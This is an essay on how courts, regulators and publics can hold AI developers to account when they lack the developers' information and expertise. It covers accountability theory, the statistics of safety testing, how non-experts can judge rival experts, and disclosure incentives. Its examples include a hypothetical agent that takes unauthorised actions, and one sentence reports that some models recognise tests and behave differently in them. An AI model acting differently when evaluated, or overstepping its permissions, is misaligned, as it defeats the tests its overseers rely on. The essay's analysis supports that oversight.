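# Expertise asymmetry between AI developers and the courts, legislatures, regulators and publics that hold them to account

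## What a forum is and why developers know more than it does

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have to answer for it to courts, legislatures, regulators and the public. Most of these bodies cannot test what the companies tell them. A developer has built the system, holds the records of its training and employs the people who ran the tests, while a judge or a member of parliament usually has a written summary and a few hours of testimony. Part of this imbalance is information asymmetry, which means the developer holds facts that the other side has not seen. The rest is expertise asymmetry, which means the judge could not assess those facts even if the developer handed over every record.

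The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers base much of what they say about these models on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. An audit is broader than an evaluation. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard. Auditors may rely on evaluations, but a developer can also evaluate its own models and publish the results without an outside check.

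### Informing, questioning and judging

Writers on AI accountability often start from a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public officials in the European Union in mind. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies the definition to public bodies that use algorithms, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same elements to AI in general. Here the actor is the developer, and its account is what it tells the forum about a system or its own conduct, including its reasons.

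Bovens divides the process into three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct, providing data on outcomes or procedures and, after a failure, explanations. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences may follow, such as a fine, a civil remedy, a veto, a resignation or bad publicity. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Bovens holds that it does, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition still covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

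On this definition, a developer that publishes a long safety report has not yet been through an accountability process. Publication is a form of transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition for accountability. The report may give a forum the information it needs, but no particular body has to read it, ask about it or rule on it.

A developer faces several forums at once, and their powers differ. A court can make a party hand over evidence before trial (discovery), decide liability and order a remedy. A legislature can call witnesses and write new law, but it does not normally rule on a single company's case. A regulator has the powers its statute grants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, authorises medical devices that contain AI, and it can review evidence before sale, order a recall and withdraw authorisation. The public can demand little by right and passes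 judgement through votes, purchases and reputation. Intermediaries assess the developer's account on a forum's behalf. Expert witnesses give opinions to courts, technical advisers brief legislators, and private auditors report on whatever their agreement with the developer lets them see. Government AI institutes test models, often without powers of their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute could not compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block its release. Bovens described audit offices and ombudsmen as being in the same position, since they expose problems and make recommendations but usually leave enforcement to a parliament or a minister.

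If the forum cannot follow the explanation, the informing stage can still go ahead on paper, because the developer can file every document on time. But Rost points out that Bovens's information condition requires the forum to understand the conduct, whereas his judgement condition requires it to have power. Questioning suffers most directly, because a committee that does not know how a test works cannot tell an evasive answer from a full one and does not know what to ask next. Busuioc adds that designers build value choices into a system, such as which kinds of error to tolerate, and that outsiders cannot challenge a choice unless they know that somebody made it. An organisation's size makes matters worse, because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to its conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In a large AI company, several teams may each know part of the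 answer, and the executive who testifies may honestly not know it.

A forum can still impose consequences on a developer whose work it doesn't understand. A regulator, for example, can order a company to switch a system off without understanding its architecture. But a forum in this position will punish or approve on some other ground, such as the witness's manner, the company's reputation or a recent scandal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that all of Bovens's components would fail together, because each depends on the forum's ability to evaluate performance independently. That argument concerns a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than its overseers and might evade their sanctions. Today's developers are companies, and courts can impose financial penalties on them and sanction their directors.

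### One claim and what it takes to check it

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The developer tells a regulator that the agent takes unauthorised actions, such as opening files the customer has put off limits, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. As evidence, it cites 3,000 tests in which its staff saw no such action. The regulator may lack the information, expertise or resources to check the claim, and there may be behaviour that neither side can explain.

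The first part of the gap is information. The regulator has not seen the list of test tasks, the logs, the rule staff used to decide what counted as unauthorised, or the results of any earlier tests. The developer has all of this and can close this part of the gap completely by disclosing it, provided that it is honest about what it holds.

The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was only partly about missing information. Its maker kept the method secret, and Rost argues that forced disclosure would restore oversight, since any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool. Journalists at ProPublica tested it without knowing the method. They compared its scores with what defendants later did, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of others. The company replied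 with a different standard of fairness. As Busuioc recounts, computer scientists then found that a risk score could not satisfy both standards at once, so a judge who had the source code would still have had to choose between them.

### Why the logs are not enough

Back to the agent. The regulator now has the logs and has to decide whether 3,000 clean tests support the claim. They do not. Let p be the agent's true failure rate. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

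(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) sets out the derivation. For 3,000 tests the bound is 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate that the developer claims. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, the claimed rate would mean at most 100 unauthorised actions daily, but the test results are consistent with up to 1,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the very large number of trials needed to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

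The formula gives these chances of a clean result for different true failure rates:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests show no failure | Chance that 30,000 tests show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 86% | 22% |

The developer may well be right about its agent, but its evidence does very little to separate a true claim from a false one. An agent that fails twice as often as claimed would still pass all 3,000 tests more than half the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, proves more generally that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. The table also shows that a regulator that insisted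 on a perfect record would turn away many developers whose claims were true. An agent that fails only once in 20,000 tasks easily meets the claim, yet it would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. A longer run of tests that allowed a few failures would be fairer, but would cost more.

Any statistician could explain this much in an afternoon, but answering other questions requires knowing how such agents work. The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble real use, and someone has to judge whether they do. The tests must also be independent. If the developer ran 300 different tasks ten times each, and the agent behaved the same way on every repeat, then n is really 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. The failure rate also depends on how the developer defined "unauthorised", because the same logs would contain more failures under a broader definition.

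Published results raise the same difficulties. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that developers had reported. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly, Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each, and in its Gemini report, Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without saying out of how many, a reader cannot tell whether there were exactly zero failures. The paper examined only one early document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

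A regulator could have every log and every count and still miss all of these points. This is the difference between information asymmetry and expertise asymmetry, which researchers have also had to separate in experiments. In some studies of debate, AI systems argue before a judge about a text that the judge has not seen, and may quote verified passages from it. Each quotation narrows the information gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that researchers could learn little from this design about a judge who is less capable than the debaters. On tasks where the debaters had no private information, the results were mixed.

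A technical disclosure may not help a court to understand why a system produced a particular result, so *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* distinguishes formal disclosure from meaningful explanation. In September 2026 the journalist Jacek Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quoted Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

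### Tools, staff and unexplained behaviour

Suppose the regulator hires a statistician and an engineer who has built agents, and they want to run the missing 27,000 tests. At half an hour per test, they would need 13,500 hours of running time on suitable computers, plus a realistic copy of the software that customers use. If one person then needs ten minutes to check each log, the checking would take 4,500 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The regulator now knows what to do but cannot afford the computing and staff time. The developer's own logs would not help, since they cover only the 3,000 tests that the developer chose to run.

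This kind of shortage gets too little attention. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry in litigation and notes that people discuss expertise, computing power and infrastructure less often than access to the model. Regulators have reason to worry about all of these. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler, who wrote in 2023 that many agencies lacked both the legal authority to demand code and models and the technical ability to audit them. Even a strong regulator such as the FDA can run short of staff. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Rost judges that its reviewers can assess each device individually, but that the whole portfolio strains an agency that has cut its workforce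 by about 15%.

Money would solve that, but not necessarily the last difficulty. A regulator that had run its 30,000 tests and found no failure might then ask the developer why the agent respects its limits and whether it will keep doing so with a new customer's software. The developer's engineers may not know, because they did not write a rule for each situation. Busuioc describes how a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns from data which features matter, and how those features may correspond to nothing that a person would recognise, even a person who designed the system. Engineers can build a second, simpler model to explain the first, but it only approximates the original and may rely on different variables. US regulators similarly acknowledged, in a joint statement that NTIA quotes, that the workings of many automated systems are unclear to most people and,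 in some cases, to the developer too.

The developer lacks the explanation too, so strictly speaking this is not an asymmetry, but to the forum it can look exactly like concealment. A court can order a company to produce a document and punish it for refusing, but it cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. The developer has still watched the system in far more situations than the regulator has, and may have a better sense of where it goes wrong. Even without an explanation, the regulator can ask for tests in the new customer's setting or limit the agent to tasks like those already tested, and it need not accept the engineers' confidence in place of a reason. The further tests could mislead the regulator, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

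## How a non-expert can judge an expert's claim

A forum that cannot check a developer's claim has to rely on somebody who can. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational even for a person who could never follow the expert's reasons. A layperson may have no evidence for a claim, have no way to gather any and perhaps be unable to understand it. They may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, for instance if they know that the expert carried out the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig holds that this is enough to justify believing the claim. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

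Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. The executive who presents a developer's safety report may likewise be a layperson on most of what it covers.

Hardwig says that a layperson may raise an objection but must let the expert decide whether it is a good one. He makes an exception if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself. The exception often applies in AI, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepts that public bodies cannot avoid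 depending on experts, but warns that deferring to them tends to close off debate.

In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Scott Brewer argues that judges and juries who do not understand the aims and methods of science can choose between contradictory scientific witnesses only by outward signs such as credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls such a choice epistemically arbitrary, meaning that it gives no good reason to think the chosen witness is right. He finds it disturbingly close to having twelve people who are not mathematicians listen to two groups of mathematicians and decide whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A legal decision that depends on such a choice is also unjustified in law, he argues, because it breaches a norm he calls intellectual due process.

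Hardwig and Brewer disagree less than they appear to. Hardwig is mostly concerned with a layperson facing one expert or a united field. He concedes that when experts are divided, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or choose on a non-rational basis. A court cannot suspend judgement for long, so much depends on whether outward signs are ever real evidence of which expert is right.

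Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that novices can sometimes judge which of two rival experts to believe, even when they cannot use any opinion of their own about the subject. He listed five kinds of evidence they might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these depend on comparing experts, so a regulator that has heard only from the developer has to find a second expert before it can make much use of them.

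### Arguments and replies

Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can rarely accept the conclusion because of the argument itself. But a novice can watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to answer, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows the subject better.

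A statistician tells the regulator that 3,000 tests without a failure are too few to support the developer's claim that its agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The developer's scientist replies that experienced staff designed the tests carefully. Even an official who knows no statistics can see that this reply doesn't address the number of tests. The official can also check some of the scientist's statements without expertise, such as how many tests the company ran and on what date, by comparing them with the records. If the scientist gets these wrong, the official should trust the rest of the testimony less.

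In Goldman's account, a novice cannot tell whether a rebuttal is any good, so an expert who answers every point with confident nonsense can easily appear to be winning the debate. Speed and fluency are even weaker signs of expertise, since a lawyer can coach a witness in both. Goldman credits Brewer with the point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

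An outside critic may fail to answer the company's scientist for reasons unrelated to skill, such as when the answer is in logs that only the company holds. A regulator that counted this silence against the critic would reward the developer for secrecy. It would do better to ask the critic which records they need and then request them from the developer.

### When ten experts agree

Support from nine more scientists may not make a developer's claim more credible. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

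He shows this with Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far to change a belief on new evidence. If an expert endorses a safety claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her endorsement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A regulator that started at 50% confidence should now be 80% confident. If a second expert of the same quality examines the claim independently and also endorses it, the odds go up by another factor of 4, and confidence rises to about 94%. But if the second expert only repeats the first, the factor is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. The same is true if he doesn't always repeat her but is just as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right.

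Most experts fall somewhere between copying and full independence, and a standard formula from statistics covers the middle ground. Let n experts each estimate an agent's failure rate. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

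m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten experts whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 give a regulator about as much information as 1.8 independent experts (10/5.5).

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between experts' opinions is r, an open letter carries no more weight than 1/r independent opinions, however many experts sign it. At r = 0.5, a thousand signatures carry no more weight than two independent opinions. Three experts at r = 0.1 carry more weight than a hundred at r = 0.5, which fits Goldman's view that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more independent or more reliable.

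The formula simplifies by treating the experts as equally good and every pair as equally correlated, and it applies more directly to numerical estimates than to yes-or-no opinions. The larger problem is that r is hard to measure. Measuring it would take many past questions with known answers, so a forum has to guess from what the experts have in common. AI researchers may have trained in the same few groups, use the same published tests and work for the same employers. Most importantly, they may all be reading the same data. If the developer left some failed tests out of its logs, ten outside reviewers of those logs will all miss them, however honest they are.

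Goldman rejected John Pollock's suggestion to treat experts as independent until someone shows otherwise. Even when two people in the same field have not influenced each other directly, he replied, a third person has very often influenced both. He describes two situations in which a second opinion gives a forum more evidence. The second expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have started from the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had not considered, and found answers to them. An engineer who ran 500 new tests of the agent would therefore add more than several colleagues who reread the old results.

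People can also manufacture agreement or disagreement. As *Trials & tribulations* recounts, the US Supreme Court complained in 1858 that litigants could obtain opposing opinions from self-described experts "in any amount". *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) warns that interested parties can keep a controversy alive after specialists have settled it, and that an industry can create a false consensus by sponsoring its own science. It also points out that specialists will agree more readily on a modest claim than on a bold one. For example, researchers who all accept that an AI agent "performed well in testing" may disagree sharply about whether it is safe to sell.

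### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. A university or professional body certifies someone who has mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental, so the certificate is only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that scientific evidence cast serious doubt on their expertise.

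A forum assessing an AI expert would look at degrees, publications and work experience. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can do research, but it may be weak evidence that they can judge a particular company's agent. The most relevant experience is often a job at a developer, because few other organisations build frontier models. Developers then in effect certify the people who assess them. A former employee may be an excellent and independent witness, but the forum cannot learn this from the job title. Insisting on formal qualifications would not help much either. Caudill and colleagues note that many kinds of expertise have no certificate, and that experience in a field is a better way to separate experts from non-experts. They point to US courts that have accepted a trainer of drug-detection dogs as an expert because of his experience.

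A witness's interests are easier for an outsider to assess. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing, the novice is justified in trusting the second expert more. Bias can distort the judgement of even a sincere expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could reflect which drugs the companies chose to study. Still, a reader can learn little from a company study that avoids an unfavourable conclusion, because nearly all company studies avoid one.

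In a hearing about AI, a committee can ask whether a witness holds shares in a developer, hopes to work for one, or would lose access to its models after a critical report. It should put similar questions to the critics, who may sell a rival product or raise money by warning of danger. These questions work only if the witnesses answer honestly and their interests differ. Goldman is more worried about a bias that runs through a whole field, for example when researchers overstate their evidence to attract funding. Both witnesses may then share the bias, in which case comparing them will not reveal it. The AI field may be prone to this, because a company seeking investment and a campaigner seeking stricter rules can both gain from exaggerating what a model can do.

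### Track records

Goldman thinks that past performance may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use it even in fields whose questions they cannot answer, because anyone can check later some statements that only experts can judge at first. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps making correct statements of this kind must know something that others do not. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, since many repairs were possible and a lucky guess is unlikely. Once a novice has identified a few experts this way, their pupils and the people they recommend also gain some credibility.

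Rost recounts that Dressel and Farid found COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, only marginally better at prediction than untrained volunteers. A judge could conclude from this finding alone that the tool deserved less deference than a technical instrument usually gets.

A regulator could ask AI experts for forecasts that it can later check against customers' reports. Each side could forecast how many unauthorised actions customers will report in the agent's first million tasks. The developer's claim implies fewer than 100. If customers report 600, and they identify such actions correctly, the developer was wrong, and the regulator can know this without understanding neural networks. If they report only 20, the regulator learns less, because customers may have missed other unauthorised actions.

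Most AI experts have short track records. Current kinds of AI system are new and developers keep replacing them, so someone who judged an earlier model well may be wrong about the next. With so few forecasts, luck is also hard to rule out. A person who guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions will get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Among 20 such guessers, about one will score that well on average, and that person is the most likely to be invited to testify. Vague forecasts also make a good record easier to fake, because the forecaster can claim success whatever happens.

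A good track record is weak evidence that an expert can predict rare disasters. Someone who knows nothing about AI could predict every year that no AI system will cause a catastrophe, and would be right until one happened. A non-expert can check forecasts of frequent, minor failures much sooner, but skill in predicting those may not carry over to rare, serious ones.

Goldman admits that a juror has no opportunity to research the witnesses' track records. Brewer's complaint is therefore strongest for a jury, which hears unfamiliar experts once and has to reach a verdict. A regulator that sees the same experts for years can keep its own record of their predictions. The signs a non-expert relies on may also be better than chance but still too weak for the decision at hand. A modest reason to prefer one expert might justify asking the developer for more tests, but not a finding that the developer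 caused someone's death.

### Discussing a field and contributing to it

Some forums try to rely less on these signs by learning about the subject. Caudill's co-authors, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, have classified the kinds of expertise that people can gain this way. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to speak specialists' language and discuss their work competently, which people can acquire by spending enough time among specialists, even if they cannot do the work themselves. Peer reviewers, specialist journalists and managers of scientific projects may have it. Contributory experts also need it to coordinate with colleagues whose tasks differ from their own.

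Reading is not enough to gain expertise, because expertise depends on tacit knowledge. People use this knowledge without being able to state its rules, and they acquire it by spending time with others who have it. A person who reads only the research papers does not know which ones specialists ignore, and can get a false idea of what specialists believe and how certain they are. Caudill and colleagues warn that these papers are so hard to read that people who finish them feel they have mastered the subject.

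*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) uses the example of ACT-UP, a group of AIDS activists, to argue that even marginalised groups can successfully challenge credentialed experts on highly technical matters. It adds that this probably takes a lot of organisation and hard work, and succeeds only within a narrow scope.

Interactional expertise can help a regulator but may not be enough. Suppose the regulator hires a journalist who has spent five years among engineers who build AI agents but has never built one. She would know to ask whether any of the 3,000 tests were repeats of the same task. She would recognise an evasive answer, and could tell the regulator which outside engineers their peers regard as careful. But the software that produced the logs might have recorded when the agent changed a file and not when it only opened one. An engineer who had set up such software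 might suspect this quickly, but the journalist could easily miss it. She also could not run the further tests herself.

Interactional expertise is therefore enough to question a developer well, and often enough to choose an adviser, but the regulator needs some contributory experts, on staff or on contract, to verify the developer's work. It does not need many, and its senior officials need not be among them, just as a project manager can direct specialists without being able to do their jobs. In frontier AI, the engineers most worth talking to often work for developers, so an official who learns the language from them may also absorb their assumptions and become more likely to make the same errors.

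Judges are in a harder position because they hear cases from many fields and cannot spend years in each. Caudill and colleagues conclude that judges normally lack both kinds of expertise. But they think that practice in listening to experts sharpens the social judgement that everyone uses on plumbers and politicians. They draw on Jaakko Taipale's study of eleven verdicts on traumatic brain injury from the Helsinki district court. The judges could not assess the medicine, so they attended to what the experts said about one another's claims and standing. However, these judges saw the same experts repeatedly in the same kind of case, which few American federal judges do. Taipale also cautioned that the view that prevailed in court did not necessarily reflect medical consensus.

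*Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges overestimate their own abilities, and that some do not appoint an independent expert because they don't see that they need one. According to Caudill and colleagues, Brewer proposed giving decisions that depend on expert claims to people with both legal authority and scientific training. James Dillon objected in 2018 that there are too many sciences for this to work, and proposed that courts instead employ a staff with at least interactional expertise in the fields that come up most often. Dillon's proposal seems more practical for AI. An adviser on that staff could tell the judge which of two conflicting answers avoided the question. But if the case depended on whether the developer had run its tests properly, the court would still need someone who could rerun them.

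## When a better-informed party has reason to tell the truth

A forum can sometimes learn what a developer knows without rerunning its tests. Economists have long studied when a seller will reveal a product's quality to a buyer who doesn't know it, and much of their reasoning applies to developers and regulators. In the simplest models, a buyer with no technical knowledge only needs an idea of what the seller wants and the sense to ask why the seller left something out.

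### Why silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist that sells boxes of up to 100 apples. The buyer cannot see inside a box but knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If it promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no promise is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

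Economists call this unravelling, because one group of sellers after another gains by disclosing what it knows. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, which gives a score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. Each wants the regulator to think as well of its system as possible. If nobody published, the regulator would expect a score of 0.5 from each developer, so every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, the regulator should expect an average of 0.25 from the rest, so everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 gains by publishing too. The next cut-off is 0.125, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

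Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show. If the decision-maker can detect that information is missing, its best response is to assume the worst about it, and the firm's best response is then to disclose everything. Grossman stresses that the argument does not require competition and holds even for a monopolist that deals with the buyer only once.

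The regulator in this example has to understand the score, but not the model that was tested. It must also know that the result exists and be able to rely on any figure the developer publishes, and publishing must cost the developer almost nothing. Grossman concluded that no law needs to compel disclosure under these conditions, but he told readers to treat that conclusion "with extreme caution" because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

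### When there may be no result to report

Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why. According to Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, investors in Dye's model cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or never received any.

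For a developer, let p be the probability that it ran no test, and let T be the score below which developers keep their results to themselves. A developer that scored exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T has to equal the average score that the regulator expects from silent developers. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the general equation. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it becomes

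T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

The first term in the numerator covers developers with no result, whose expected score is 1/2. The second covers those that tested and scored below T, who average T/2. The denominator is the share of all developers that stay silent. Rearranging gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If the share of developers with no test result, p, is 1/4, the disclosure threshold, T, is 1/3, so developers withhold the bottom third of results. Out of 1,200 developers, 300 would have run no test. Of the 900 that did, 300 would score below 1/3 and stay silent. The 600 silent developers would then have an average expected score of 1/3, which is what the regulator assumes.

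| Chance that a developer ran no test (p) | Results withheld | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | bottom 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | bottom 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | bottom 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | bottom 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | bottom 41% | 71% | 29% |

When a few developers really have no test result, many more can conceal bad ones. If only one developer in a hundred has no result, the worst 9% can still hide theirs by staying silent. The regulator is right on average, because it marks every silent developer down to 0.09, but it cannot tell a dangerous system from an untested one. It also rates an honest developer that never ran the test far too low.

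An inconclusive test has the same effect as a missing one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who knows the product is poor but keeps quiet, so that buyers may think the test was inconclusive. Smith adds that p can include managers who are informed but cannot credibly convey what they know. The model can therefore cover gaps in expertise. If a quarter of developers hold results that the regulator could not follow, the third of the remaining developers with the worst results can stay silent and pass for members of that group, even though every developer ran the test.

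### A duty to publish and a duty to test

A law that makes developers publish every result they have would prevent concealment if they all obeyed it, but it could also discourage testing. The regulator would know that a developer that published nothing had run no test, and so should expect a score of 0.5. If the developer ran the test, its score would also average 0.5, but it would have to pay for the test. A developer that cares only about the regulator's opinion would therefore not run it.

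Without a mandatory disclosure law, a silent developer looks as though it has something to hide if the regulator knows that any developer could easily have run the test. It can clear itself only by testing and publishing the results. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller will fail to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, likewise find that firms learn more about their products' risks under voluntary disclosure, because they can keep quiet about bad news. They think society could be better off under voluntary disclosure for this reason, even though mandatory disclosure is clearly better once the firm has the information.

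If every developer must run a given test and publish the outcome, p falls to zero, and a missing result means that the developer broke the rule. The regulator then has to be able to tell whether a developer ran the test, which is much easier than judging the system.

The duty also has to specify the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could get more information by raising the standard for certification. A developer that can choose its own test for an agent might pick 3,000 easy tasks and a certificate saying only that the agent passed. A rule that covers only the final run is also weak, because the developer can run the test privately until the agent passes. But writing a good rule takes some of the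 expertise that the regulator lacks, and a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing costs money and gives people false reassurance.

### Disclosure to people who cannot interpret it

Grossman's analysis leaves out facts that are hard to explain. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand what a doctor has contributed to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but "best" is too vague for the patient to check. An AI developer faces much the same choice between a technical report that few officials can follow and an assurance that its model is safe.

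The problem gets worse when there are more facts than the audience can take in. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts, and shows that the seller will present the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 unrelated tests, again with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a committee has time to look at three. The best three will average about 0.90. If the committee believes there were only three tests, it will rate the system at 0.90. If it knows there were 20, it can assume that the other 17 scores were lower than these three, and will correctly estimate an overall average of about 0.5. Knowing how many tests a developer ran can therefore be more useful than closely reading the ones it presents.

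A developer has less reason to publish when only some of its audience can understand the disclosure. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) examines markets of this kind. As a simple illustration, suppose publishing hurts the developer as much as losing 0.1 on the regulator's scale, perhaps because rivals learn something from the report. If everyone understands the scores, a developer publishes only when its score beats the average among silent developers by more than 0.1, and the bottom 20% stay silent. If only half the audience understands, and the other half keeps the same opinion whatever the developer publishes, the bottom 40% stay silent. If only a fifth understands, nobody publishes. In general, developers scoring below 2c/s stay silent, where c is the loss from publishing and s is the share of the audience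 that understands.

*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) shows the same pattern for a monopolist whose product may have bad effects that some consumers have never thought of. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose. It discloses more when it can aim the information at people who already know of the problem. A developer might likewise tell a technical agency in confidence what it would not tell the public. That could still serve the public if the agency can act on what it learns. A regulator can learn from this that s depends on whose opinion counts. If a large agency lets three competent engineers decide whether a report is adequate, everyone the developer has to satisfy understands the report.

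Grossman also saw that a buyer may not know what to ask. If only a few facts matter, the buyer can ask for them and treat a refusal as bad news. A house has too many possible defects for the buyer to ask about each one, so the law may require the seller to reveal anything important. Grossman warned that sellers who fear a lawsuit under such a broad duty may disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and the buyer then has to pay someone to find what matters.

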